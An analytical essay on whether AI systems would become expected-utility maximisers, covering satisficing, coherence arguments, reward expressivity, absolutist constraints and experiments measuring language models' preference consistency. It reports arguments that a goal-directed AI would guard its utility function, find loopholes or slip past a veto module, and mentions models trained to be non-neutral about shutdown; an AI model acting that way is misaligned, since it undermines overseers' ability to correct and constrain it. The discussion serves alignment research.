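The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in the 1950s that people seldom look for the best option. Instead they satisfice, which means they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues later proposed that people and other animals have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules, or heuristics, that each work well in certain situations.

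When there isn't much data, a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one, and it takes less computation. Suppose a delivery app has to estimate each restaurant's average preparation time. The restaurants' true averages typically differ from 30 minutes by about 3 minutes, and single orders typically differ from their restaurant's average by about 9 minutes. If the app assumes 30 minutes for every restaurant, its average squared error is 3² = 9. If it uses the average of a restaurant's last n orders, its average squared error is 9²/n, which is 27 after three orders. The more complex method does better only once a restaurant has had more than nine orders, because with fewer than nine, the difference between the restaurant's recorded average and 30 minutes is mostly noise.

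An ideal statistician who knew the figures of 3 and 9 minutes could beat both methods by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, which would have a squared error of 81/(n + 9), or 6.75 after three orders. So the simple rule beats a more complicated method that uses its data badly, but not an expected utility maximiser with accurate beliefs. The simple rule is attractive because the app's developers may not know the 3-minute and 9-minute figures, and finding them out takes effort.

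An agent could try to take account of that effort by calculating how much calculation is worthwhile, but this problem is usually harder than the original one. Gigerenzer and two colleagues, quoted by Rich and colleagues, write that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". In the 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a way round this called bounded optimality. The designer, rather than the agent, tries to find the program that would achieve the highest expected utility on a given machine in a given environment, including the effects of the time the program takes. The agent then just runs that program.

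Suppose a delivery drone loses 2 points for every second it spends planning. One program takes 10 seconds and finds a route worth 100 points, for a total of 80. Another takes 1 second and finds a route worth 90, for a total of 88, so it is the better program. On a computer ten times as fast, the first program would score 98 and the second 89.8, so the first would be better.

This moves the difficulty from the agent to whatever designs it. Rich and colleagues examine theories on which evolution gave people a good set of heuristics, or a mind that makes the best use of limited resources. They prove that finding such a design is intractable in general, so an appeal to evolution doesn't explain how people decide well. AI developers have no general way round this either, and can't count on finding the best possible program for their hardware. But they only need a program that does well on their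 users' problems, and trial and error can often find one.

### When a satisficer and a maximiser act alike

In some problems, a maximiser would satisfice. Suppose an agent sees offers one at a time, each a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Seeing an offer costs 0.02, and the agent can see as many as it likes. Its payoff is the offer it accepts minus what it has spent.

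An agent that maximises expected payoff has to work out when another look is worth the cost. Suppose its current offer is r. The next offer will be better with probability 1 − r, and by an average of (1 − r)/2 when it is, so the expected improvement is (1 − r)²/2. This equals the cost of 0.02 when (1 − r)² = 0.04, which gives r = 0.8. The agent should therefore accept the first offer above 0.8. The table compares this rule with some others.

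| Rule | Average number of offers seen | Average offer accepted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer above 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Accept the first offer above 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Accept the first offer above 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| See 50 offers and take the best | 50 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

In the last row, the agent can go back to an earlier offer, but it still loses money because it spends 1 unit on looking. This cost is why trying to find the best offer is different from trying to get the best payoff.

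A satisficer that accepts any offer of at least 0.8 makes the same choices as the maximiser for every possible series of offers, without using probabilities or utilities. But this match depends on how much viewing each offer reduces the payoff. If the reduction is 0.08 per offer, the best threshold falls to 0.6, which gives an average payoff of 0.6. A satisficer that kept its threshold at 0.8 would average only 0.5. To keep up with the maximiser, it would need a way to lower its threshold when the reduction grows.

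Such cases may support expected utility as the standard for judging methods of making decisions, but they refute it as a method only for hard problems. Here the maximiser's calculation takes a few lines, and an AI could easily do it.

The second half is circular if the example is its only support. Ranking the rules by average payoff, as the table does, already assumes that a high expected payoff makes a method good. A judge who cared only about the worst possible result would recommend taking the first offer, whatever it was, because that can never lose more than 0.02. The 0.8 rule has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of needing more than 50 offers, which would guarantee a loss. Defending the average as the right standard requires a separate argument, such as one based on the axioms or on long-run results.

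The example does show that someone can accept expected utility as the standard for decisions without using it as the method for making them. The standard is often much easier to apply than the method. Finding the best choice may be intractable, but developers can estimate a program's average performance by running it on a few thousand typical problems. The standard can also help to explain behaviour. In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) suggests that scientists can look for systematic differences between people and an ideal model, which may reveal previously unknown limits on people's mental resources.

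*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that maximising expected utility is not always resource rational, meaning that the computation it requires isn't always the best use of limited resources. The paper recommends analysing AI systems by their resource rationality instead, as a more feasible standard. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to predict what an AI will do, because a prediction that ignores the limits on computation will often be wrong. But the recommendation departs less from expected utility theory than it seems to. As the paper notes, most work on resource rationality still represents preferences with utility functions and mainly adds a penalty for computation. Expected utility theory can describe the trade-off an agent makes when it stops thinking because more thought isn't worth the time, even if the agent didn't calculate that trade-off.

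### Agents as active predictors

Treating agents as utility maximisers assumes unlimited computing power, which Levine considers a serious drawback. Levine contrasts this approach with one from neuroscience that treats agents as active predictors. An active predictor approximates what its evidence implies by choosing, from a simpler family of beliefs, the member closest to the exact answer. For example, an agent that tracks 300 facts might treat them all as independent, and so need only 300 probabilities instead of one for each of the 10⁹⁰ combinations. It would then miss some connections, such as the one between rain and wet streets. The measure of closeness, called variational free energy, is designed so that the agent never has to add up all the combinations.

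The active predictor's goal is also a probability distribution, written g, which gives high probabilities to the observations it wants. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

expected surprise, relative to g, of what it will observe − information it expects to gain

The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), which is large when g(x) is small. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution gives nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C. The creature finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

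In a simplified case with only two observations, g gives 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. With natural logarithms, the surprise is about 0.11 for warm and 2.30 for cold. If the creature has a 95% chance of being warm with a coat and a 50% chance without one, its expected surprise is about 0.22 with the coat and 1.20 without it. This is an expected utility calculation with the signs reversed. Levine gives the general translation. If the utility of a history is the sum of log g(x) over everything the agent observes, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. The translation covers only utilities that depend on observations and add up over time, so it shares the feature that de Blanc found questionable.

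Because of the information term, an active predictor always gives information some value, whereas a utility maximiser values it only if it might improve a later choice or if its utility function happens to reward knowing things. A fair coin toss carries log 2, or about 0.69, units of information, so an active predictor would accept up to 0.69 units of extra surprise to learn how it landed, even if the result had no bearing on anything else.

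This apparent waste can be reasonable, because working out in advance which facts will prove useful can require long-range planning that is beyond a limited agent. Levine describes the information term as a substitute that takes less computation than that planning, since it is calculated only one step ahead. Like the satisficer's threshold, it suits some environments better than others. It helps an agent explore a building it will have to work in, but would lead an agent surrounded by coin tosses to waste time on them.

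## Whether training and competition would produce utility maximisers

Even if a perfect agent would maximise expected utility, advanced AI will come close to doing so only if something causes it to. The AI might rewrite itself, its developers might correct it, or more consistent AIs might displace less consistent ones. The main arguments that advanced AI will end up this way make different assumptions about what it is like at the start, and those that assume less reach weaker conclusions.

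### An AI that rewrites itself

The most ambitious argument assumes an AI that already has a goal. In his talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He says his reasoning applies to systems built from neural networks, logical rules or anything else.

Changing its own software is unusually valuable for such a system, because a chess program that finds a faster way to search will play better in every later game. But a change could corrupt the system's goals, so Omohundro expects the system to study itself and make its goals explicit before changing anything, even if its developers left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. The system must also weigh conflicting goals. A robot with the goals of playing both chess and draughts must decide how much chess a game of draughts is worth, and a utility function can record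 the answer.

Omohundro thinks the AI would then protect this function, with a few exceptions. For example, it might add a desire for revenge and let its rivals see the change, because a credible threat could deter them from attacking.

But an inconsistent agent might not want its preferences repaired. Omohundro's traveller goes in circles between three cities and prefers Chicago to Memphis. A successor with transitive preferences has to break the circle somewhere. Suppose it does so by preferring Memphis to Chicago. It will then pay to go from Chicago to Memphis, which the original traveller considers worse. Bales uses a case like this to argue that an AI may have reasons to keep its inconsistent preferences. The traveller would probably accept the repair if it expected to go round the circle many times, since every round costs three fares. But if it expected to choose between Chicago and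 Memphis only once, it would do better to stay as it was.

The AI would also have to identify its goals before it could write them down. Nobody can yet reliably read a large neural network's goals from its billions of numbers, and an AI that inspected its own numbers would at first have the same difficulty. So Omohundro's argument applies to a future AI that understands neural networks much better than people do now.

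### Correction from outside

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital holds even if the AI doesn't repair itself. If an AI spent $150 on taxis and ended up where it started, a programmer who saw the bill would fix the software, and a training process that scored the AI on its remaining money would make such trips rarer. The programmer wouldn't need to know about transitivity. It is enough that a person or process detects the loss and can easily prevent it.

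This argument mainly assumes that the process shaping the AI is strong and general enough to catch such losses. Even then, Yudkowsky expects the process to remove only the inconsistencies that people could easily predict, because perfect consistency would take too much computation.

He gives an example of an inconsistency that might survive. Suppose someone asks an AI how likely it is that a mathematical statement A is true, and it answers 60%. They then ask how likely it is that A and a second statement B are both true. B is a useful step towards proving A, so the AI notices the proof when it considers the question, and it answers 80%. These answers are inconsistent because A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. But to rule out every case like this, the AI would have to think of every useful step before answering any question.

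Yudkowsky lists several ways the argument could fail. The process might produce a very capable AI without removing some particular inconsistency, or the inconsistency might do no damage. Somebody might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on far more hardware, and then stop it from modifying itself. There might even be a better decision theory that nobody has discovered. He advises developers not to make a system's safety depend on it becoming coherent, unless they have other safeguards.

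### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace makes a still weaker claim, that an inconsistent AI will face some pressure to become consistent. The pressure may come from the AI itself, from the people or processes that produce it, or from competition. She assumes only that the AI has something like preferences. Suppose a trading program sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. Grace expects a reformed version to settle on a value of about twelve and otherwise behave much as before. It would waste fewer balls and so pursue its existing aims more effectively, as a company does when it stops switching between chief executives with opposite plans.

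This pressure can exist without having much effect. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page that Grace wrote for the research project AI Impacts, lists roughly what has to be true before an agent will reform itself:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across all its preferences.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
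- The agent responds to the loss by becoming consistent. It could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, because it approved of every trade along the way.
- The agent is able to change its own preferences.

People often don't meet these conditions. We seldom meet anyone trying to run a money pump on us, and we can't edit our preferences directly. This may help explain why, as Grace points out, hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have left people inconsistent in the Allais choices. Software is easier to change, since developers can retrain a model in weeks or days. Human inconsistency therefore shows that the pressure can be weak, but it is a poor guide to how strong the pressure will be on AI.

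Pressure can also come from a mismatch between an AI and its owner. Suppose an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays, and pays $15 for one after its owner has refused to pay $13. The AI is consistent if it cares what day it is. But the owner and the AI could have done better together, which gives the owner a reason to retrain it. The AI would then resemble an agent with the owner's preferences, which may not be consistent themselves.

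### Why an AI might stay exploitable

Bales agrees that a great deal of work on making an AI competent would probably make it less exploitable. He denies that it would remove every weakness, which is what the coherence argument's Avoidance premise requires. One of his examples is a company board with three directors. Suppose they are choosing a city for their head office and rank the candidates like this:

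| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Hull | Leeds | York |
| Bob | Leeds | York | Hull |
| Carol | York | Hull | Leeds |

The majority's preferences can be cyclic even though each director's are transitive. Alice and Bob vote for Leeds over York, Bob and Carol for York over Hull, and Carol and Alice for Hull over Leeds. A landlord could in principle charge the board for moving from Leeds to Hull, from Hull to York and from York back to Leeds, with two votes in favour each time. Yet many companies in fiercely competitive markets decide by majority vote. Democracies can have the same problem when one government's preferences replace another's. Bales infers that such inconsistencies do little harm in practice, or that these ways of deciding have advantages that outweigh the harm.

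A board can protect itself from the landlord simply by refusing to reopen a settled question. It is more vulnerable to its own chair, who can pick the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If Leeds faces York first and the winner faces Hull, Hull wins, but if York faces Hull first, Leeds wins. The cycle is therefore a disadvantage, though it doesn't guarantee a loss as a money pump does. The example shows that a successful organisation can violate transitivity, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody tests thousands of versions of a board and keeps the one that performs best.

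Bales's main argument compares the benefits of being immune to money pumps with the costs. The benefits are smaller than they look, because an inconsistency does no harm if nothing exploits it. To exploit an AI's circular preferences about a rare mineral, someone would have to know about them, want to take advantage of them and have some of the mineral to trade. Even then, there are usually easier ways to take advantage of an agent, and these work even if the agent satisfies every axiom. Fraudsters feed their victims false information, investors profit from knowing the market better than others do, and powerful states make threats.

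Immunity also takes resources. Engineers could use the same effort to improve the AI's understanding of financial markets, which might protect its money better. Choosing consistently can also take a lot of computing power. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits.

That conclusion may understate the risk from adversaries, and Bales notes that access to an AI's source code could make some kinds of exploitation more likely. Anyone who has a copy of an AI can privately offer it millions of series of trades, find one on which it loses money, and then offer the same trades to the original. A human trader's inconsistencies are much harder to find this way. But the AI's owner can run the same search and fix the flaws it turns up, without making the AI consistent everywhere.

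Bales's weaker version of the premise, that an AI is consistent only in common or easily exploited situations, fits how developers find faults. Suppose they compare versions of an AI by average score, and scores vary by about 1 point from run to run. An inconsistency that loses 1 point in one run out of 10 lowers the average by 0.1, which they can detect with several hundred runs. If it loses 1 point in one run out of 10,000, it lowers the average by 0.0001, and detecting it takes several hundred million runs. Training that traces each loss to the choice that caused it needs far fewer runs, but the AI still has to encounter the situation.

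The weaker premise is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a generally intelligent AI would be consistent in situations unlike those in its training, which it would often face. It would be consistent there if training had taught it a general method, such as giving each thing one value and using that value everywhere. If training had only corrected its mistakes one by one, we would have no reason to expect it to be consistent in new situations.

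### What a reward function does

Most of this correction now happens during training, so what training puts into a system matters. Like the content recommender trained on minutes watched, a system may learn to pursue something other than its reward. The system might not receive the reward as an input or contain anything that represents it.

Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot with a reward for taking parcels to the red door, which is always at the north end of the training warehouse. One network might learn to head for red doors and another to head north. Both would earn full reward in training, but they would go in opposite directions in a warehouse whose red door is at the south end. The engineers could therefore know the reward function exactly without knowing what the robot would pursue.

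Many training methods also produce a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. If a robot earns 10 points for a delivery and each step of delay reduces the delivery's worth by a tenth, standing one step from the door is worth 9 points and standing two steps away is worth 8.1. These numbers are forecasts of reward, although they look like utilities. Some systems use their value function to choose actions, while others need it only during training, and engineers can remove it afterwards.

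The effects of training can differ greatly from what the reward favours, as in the shutdown experiments by Cullen and colleagues. Training with their reward led language models to choose mostly at random between short and long runs, but left them far from neutral about when they were shut down.

### Goals that ordinary rewards can't express

Even a system that maximised its reward perfectly would pursue only the kinds of goals that a reward can express. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that we can think of everything people mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. He called this the "reward hypothesis".

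In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when pursuing a goal can be expressed as maximising reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function u represents them, and a designer can set the reward at each step equal to the latest change in u. But this reward may depend on the whole history so far, whereas an ordinary reward, which researchers call Markov, depends only on the latest step.

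To get an ordinary reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Putting the same step t at the start of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. If one history is worth 10 and another is worth 4, and γ(t) = 0.9, the difference shrinks from 6 to 5.4. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r and factors γ such that

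u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Some simple tasks break the fifth axiom. Imagine a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and sets a switch up or down in each. Its task is to set both switches the same way, whichever way that is. An ordinary reward pays a for up and b for down in room 1, and c for up and d for down in room 2. On each round trip, the four possible policies earn:

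| Room 1 | Room 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | a + c |
| Down | Down | b + d |
| Up | Down | a + d |
| Down | Up | b + c |

The designer wants the two matching policies to be optimal, so both must earn the maximum, M. Together they earn a + b + c + d = 2M. The two mixed policies earn the same total, and neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M. Any reward that makes both matching policies optimal therefore makes the mixed policies optimal too. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, because it only multiplies c and d by a constant.

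In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the opposite task, in which the agent must act *differently* in the two states. They also give the example of a robot on a grid that must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists, and tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments. In nearly all the conditions they tested, some sets had no suitable reward.

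The switch task does have a utility function, which gives 1 to a round trip with matching switches and 0 to any other. The task breaks only the fifth axiom. In room 2, the robot should prefer up to down if it set the first switch up, and down to up if it set the first switch down, but multiplying a preference by a factor that is never negative can only shrink it, not reverse it. The designer can fix this by including the robot's previous action in its current state and giving one point for a match. Oscar_Cunningham's fruit shopper needs a similar change, because the value of another orange depends on how many are already in the basket.

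The limits are tighter if a reward must rank all policies correctly as well as identify the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, think it should, because training on a complex task seldom finds the best policy. They prove that an ordinary reward can combine several objectives only as a sum with fixed weights. It can't express strict priorities, or the aim of doing as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst. It also can't express caution about the total, such as preferring 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A utility function can express this caution. If utility is the square root of the total, the certain 5 points have a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

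Some goals don't fit a utility function over the same outcomes because they violate the original axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals with a limit on an average. Suppose a delivery drone should make as many deliveries as it can while causing no more than one noise complaint a day on average. A quiet route allows 10 deliveries a day and causes one complaint, and a direct route allows 15 and causes two, so the drone should take the quiet route. Now suppose bad weather grounds the drone on half of all days. The quiet route then averages 5 deliveries and 0.5 complaints a day, and the direct route averages 7.5 deliveries and one complaint, so the drone should take the direct route. Adding the same chance of a grounded day to both options reverses their order, which violates independence.

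*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards also exclude goals involving incomparable options, since scoring options with a single number ranks them all. Thornley and colleagues avoided this problem by making the reward depend on the agent's choices in earlier rounds.

If the designer only wants one fixed policy, none of these obstacles arises. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes, the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it doesn't. This is the twitching robot's utility function used as a training signal, and it requires the designer to already know the right action in every state.

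So reinforcement learning doesn't have to push every system towards maximising a simple total. Designers can use rewards that depend on history, or methods that handle limits and priorities directly. The theorems describe which goals a designer can express, not which goals a trained network will acquire.

### Learned utility functions or habits of choice

AI researchers disagree about what a capable network would acquire, but some expect it to contain a learned utility function. An AI that plans has to compare imagined futures, and nobody could write by hand a function that scores them all. Suppose an AI is meant to make paperclips. If its function counts the paperclips the AI can see, the AI will score highest by keeping paperclips in view. If the function counts paperclips in the AI's internal model of the world, it may stop working when the AI learns a better way to represent the world.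 So the AI would have to learn its scoring function from examples. Modern Go programs already do something similar, using a network's estimates of the chance of winning from each position to guide their search.

Such an AI would be an explicit maximiser, but its utility function could change as it learned. The function would also contain errors, and a powerful search tends to find them. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 plans that are each worth 5, and its estimates are typically off by 1. The highest estimate will be about 8.2, or about 9.9 if it considers a million plans. The more plans the AI considers, the more its choice depends on scoring errors. Its choices could still satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms don't require its utility function to be the one the designers wanted.

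Shard theory gives a different account, in which training strengthens whatever processes in the network led to reward, mainly in situations like those where they did so. The result is a collection of influences on choice, or "shards", each active in particular circumstances. Similarly, a person might want sweets when there is a bowl of them on the table, and want to be fit when a friend suggests a run, without ever having decided how much of one they would give up for the other. An agent made up of shards can plan, but no single part of it scores every possible future.

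*Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests that most safety research on strongly coherent agents will turn out not to apply to powerful AI. That conclusion is premature, because many separate influences can together produce consistent choices. On a long task, two influences that keep undoing each other's work will lower the reward, so training favours resolving the conflict. A habit of checking for wasted resources could be one of the influences that training strengthens. Shards that would otherwise keep conflicting might also benefit from a bargain, as David and John could in the pizza example.

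If one learned function guides all of an agent's choices, changing that function should affect all of them, whereas if the agent has a collection of habits, new training should mostly affect situations that resemble the training. The shutdown experiments gave a result between these two predictions, since training on simple choices carried over only partly to gambles. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the model that sometimes picked up a useless key may have been acting from habit, but it also had plans several moves long. Neither a single utility function nor a collection of habits describes these models well, though they are small and were tested on artificial tasks.

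### Training an AI to refuse

If training can produce agents that don't maximise expected utility, developers might want to train such agents on purpose. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people. Beforehand, its developers might have put the chance that they would ever want this at one in a billion, and the chance that the AI had dangerously wrong goals at one in a hundred. By those estimates, wrong goals are ten million times as likely to be the explanation, so the developers would be glad to have an AI that refused to act on its conclusion.

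An AI that refused to take any risk of killing could hardly do anything, since even driving to a shop might kill someone. Barrington's AI therefore calculates how seriously each act can be expected to violate its duties, rounds the answer, and uses ordinary expected value to choose between acts with the same rounded score. If killing one person counts as −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest tenth, a 1% risk of killing one person comes to −0.01, which rounds to zero. A 1% risk of killing a thousand people comes to −10, so the AI won't take that risk, however much good the act would do.

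This rule violates the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence in Savage's theory. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and only one chamber is loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He wouldn't pull the trigger if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, because that would certainly kill her, or if he knew that it wasn't, because there would be no point in frightening her. But he doesn't know, so the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he pulls the trigger for the chance of saving many lives, although he wouldn't if he knew whether chamber 1 was loaded.

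Ronnie would also pay a large sum not to be told where the bullet was. Suppose a fright counts as a loss of 1, Amber's death as 1,000 and the other deaths as 1,000,000. If he pulls without knowing, his expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99. If he were told, he would never pull, and his expected loss would be 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

Barrington denies that a capable AI would learn to drop its constraints to avoid losses like this. An absolutist doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes, so a worse outcome need not be a failure by its own standards. Nor would training necessarily penalise the AI for keeping its constraints. Barrington describes two ways to train such an AI. One is to punish it for taking unacceptable risks even when they turn out well. For example, an AI doctor would lose reward for prescribing a headache pill that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even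 if the patient recovers. Keeping to the constraint would then earn the most reward. The other is to combine a module that maximises reward with a separately trained module that vetoes forbidden acts. The first module would learn not to propose acts that the second would veto.

This reply rebuts the claim that training must remove the constraints, since training favours whatever the reward function scores highly. But it also makes the first kind of AI less of an exception than it seems. If the reward covers the risks an AI takes as well as the results, an AI that maximises it is an expected utility maximiser over outcomes that include those risks. Its choices look inconsistent only if we count nothing but deaths and frights as outcomes.

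The second design faces a different pressure. A maximiser that learns which acts the veto module blocks can also learn which harmful acts it mistakenly allows, and those acts may earn a lot of reward. Barrington acknowledges that an AI will look for loopholes in its duties, so developers have to specify the duties precisely and train the AI properly to follow them. The veto module would have to recognise forbidden acts even in plans that a capable optimiser had selected for their ability to get past it.

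## How consistent the choices of present AI models are

Training may push AI towards consistent preferences but may not have pushed it very far yet. Researchers have measured how consistent language models' preferences are, mostly by asking the models thousands of questions of the form "would you prefer A or B?" and checking whether one utility function can account for the answers.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

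Most of these tests use the method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They show a language model two of these, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeat the question and swap the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first. The share of answers that pick outcome x over outcome y is an estimate of P(x ≻ y), the probability that the model will choose x.

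The next step is to find utilities that would produce those probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The language model then picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve,

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

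where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the recorded answers.

Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5, and a model picks a kayak over a parrot 84% of the time and a parrot over a mug 84% of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the kayak must be 1 unit above the parrot and the parrot 1 unit above the mug. The kayak is then 2 units above the mug, so the model should pick it over the mug 98% of the time. This prediction doesn't require asking the model about kayaks and mugs, so researchers can leave some pairs out of the fitting and test the predictions on them. They usually count a prediction as correct if the fitted utilities favour the option that the model picks more often, so guessing would get half of the pairs right.

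A model's choices can fail this test, even though some utility function fits any behaviour, because the test requires utility to depend only on the outcomes and each outcome to have the same utility in every pair. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about a selection, concentrating on pairs whose fitted utilities were close and on outcomes they had seldom asked about. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same method on only 144 scenarios about education, few enough to cover all 10,296 pairs, with ten answers for each pair.

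High accuracy on the held-out pairs is evidence that a model's preferences satisfy two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, completeness and transitivity, but only for outcomes that are certain. It doesn't show that the model maximises expected utility. The distances between the fitted utilities come from how often the model picks each option. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from choices between gambles, and the two may differ.

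### Consistency and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and compared their consistency with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models with higher scores gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences, and a fitted utility function predicted more of their choices. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a single coin toss decided each pair.

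The researchers then added gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The mismatch shrank as MMLU scores rose, both for these gambles and for ones whose odds the models had to estimate, such as bets on an election. This part of the study bears on expected utility, and therefore on independence. But the average mismatch could be small even if a model violated independence, as in the Allais choices, because such violations show up only in carefully matched pairs of gambles.

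Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome. In the larger models, these predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. This suggests that the models contain information about how much they favour each outcome, as an explicit maximiser would, but it doesn't show that a model compares those values when it chooses.

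Another of the paper's findings counts against consistency. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or some other sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of n months divides the value of money by 1 + kn. This kind of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that these models put considerable weight on the future, but an agent that discounts this way can change its mind merely because time has passed.

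Suppose k is 0.2. The agent takes $1,000 now over $1,150 in a month because the later payment is worth only 1,150/1.2, or about $958, to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about 1,000/3.4 = $294 and 1,150/3.6 = $319, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. A year later it will prefer the $1,000 again, so a trader could charge it once to switch to the larger payment and again to switch back. The experiment always included an immediate $1,000, so it didn't test whether GPT-4o would reverse its choice.

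### What a forced choice can hide

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might leave some pairs undecided, and use decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness. That measure can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

Forced choices can still reveal gaps if the experiment includes better and worse versions of the same option, as the shutdown experiments by Cullen and colleagues did. *Utility Engineering* doesn't look for gaps in this way, and its fitting method could assign high variances to a pair of outcomes with a gap, making it look like a pair with very noisy utilities. Suppose a model picks each of two outcomes half the time, and the fit gives both a variance of 50. Improving one of them by 1 unit would raise its share to only Φ(1/10), or 54%. If the variances were 0.5, the same improvement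 would raise its share to 84%.

If a model answers at random when it has no preference, widespread gaps would still lower the accuracy on held-out pairs, because random answers can't be predicted reliably. High accuracy therefore limits how many gaps such a model can have. Several later experiments prevent random answers by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software selects among a model's possible answers, to zero. The software then takes the most probable answer every time. A model that leans 51% towards A and 49% towards B will always answer "A", and a tie or a gap will look like a firm preference unless swapping the order of the options changes the answer.

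### Cycles that simple noise can't explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether one utility function with some noise is the right description of a model's choices. They had seven open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. Two sets were matters of taste or morals (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit), and two were factual (which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life).

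If a model has one ranking and the noise is the same for every item, its choices should obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations of this rule were too large for a single ranking with equal noise to explain. The violations remained even among answers to one wording of the question with the options in one order. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

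Most of this evidence counts less against *Utility Engineering* than it seems to, because the Thurstonian model lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose X has an average utility of 2 and a variance of 16, while Y and Z have averages of 1 and 0 and hardly vary. An AI model with these utilities picks Y over Z almost every time and X over Y 60% of the time, but X over Z only 69% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though its choices all reflect a single ranking. The example of the athlete is different because the Thurstonian model always favours the outcome with the higher average, so no averages and variances could produce a full circle.

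How consistent a model looks therefore depends on how much noise the test allows. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies two standards to models' choices between seven moral principles. The weaker standard requires a ranking in which the model picks the higher of any two principles at least half the time, and the stricter one requires at least 90%. The choices between X, Y and Z would meet only the weaker standard, and circular choices like gpt-oss-20b's would meet neither.

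Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several rankings and uses one of them at random for each answer. Each ranking is consistent, but answers drawn from different rankings can go round in a circle, as the company board's votes did. They fitted up to five rankings to each model's answers, allowing for the models' frequent refusals to choose and claims to be picking at random. In most cases, this mixture predicted the answers to pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, which protected children and pregnant women, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers were spread over the equivalent of nearly five. People's answers to the same dilemmas needed between two and three.

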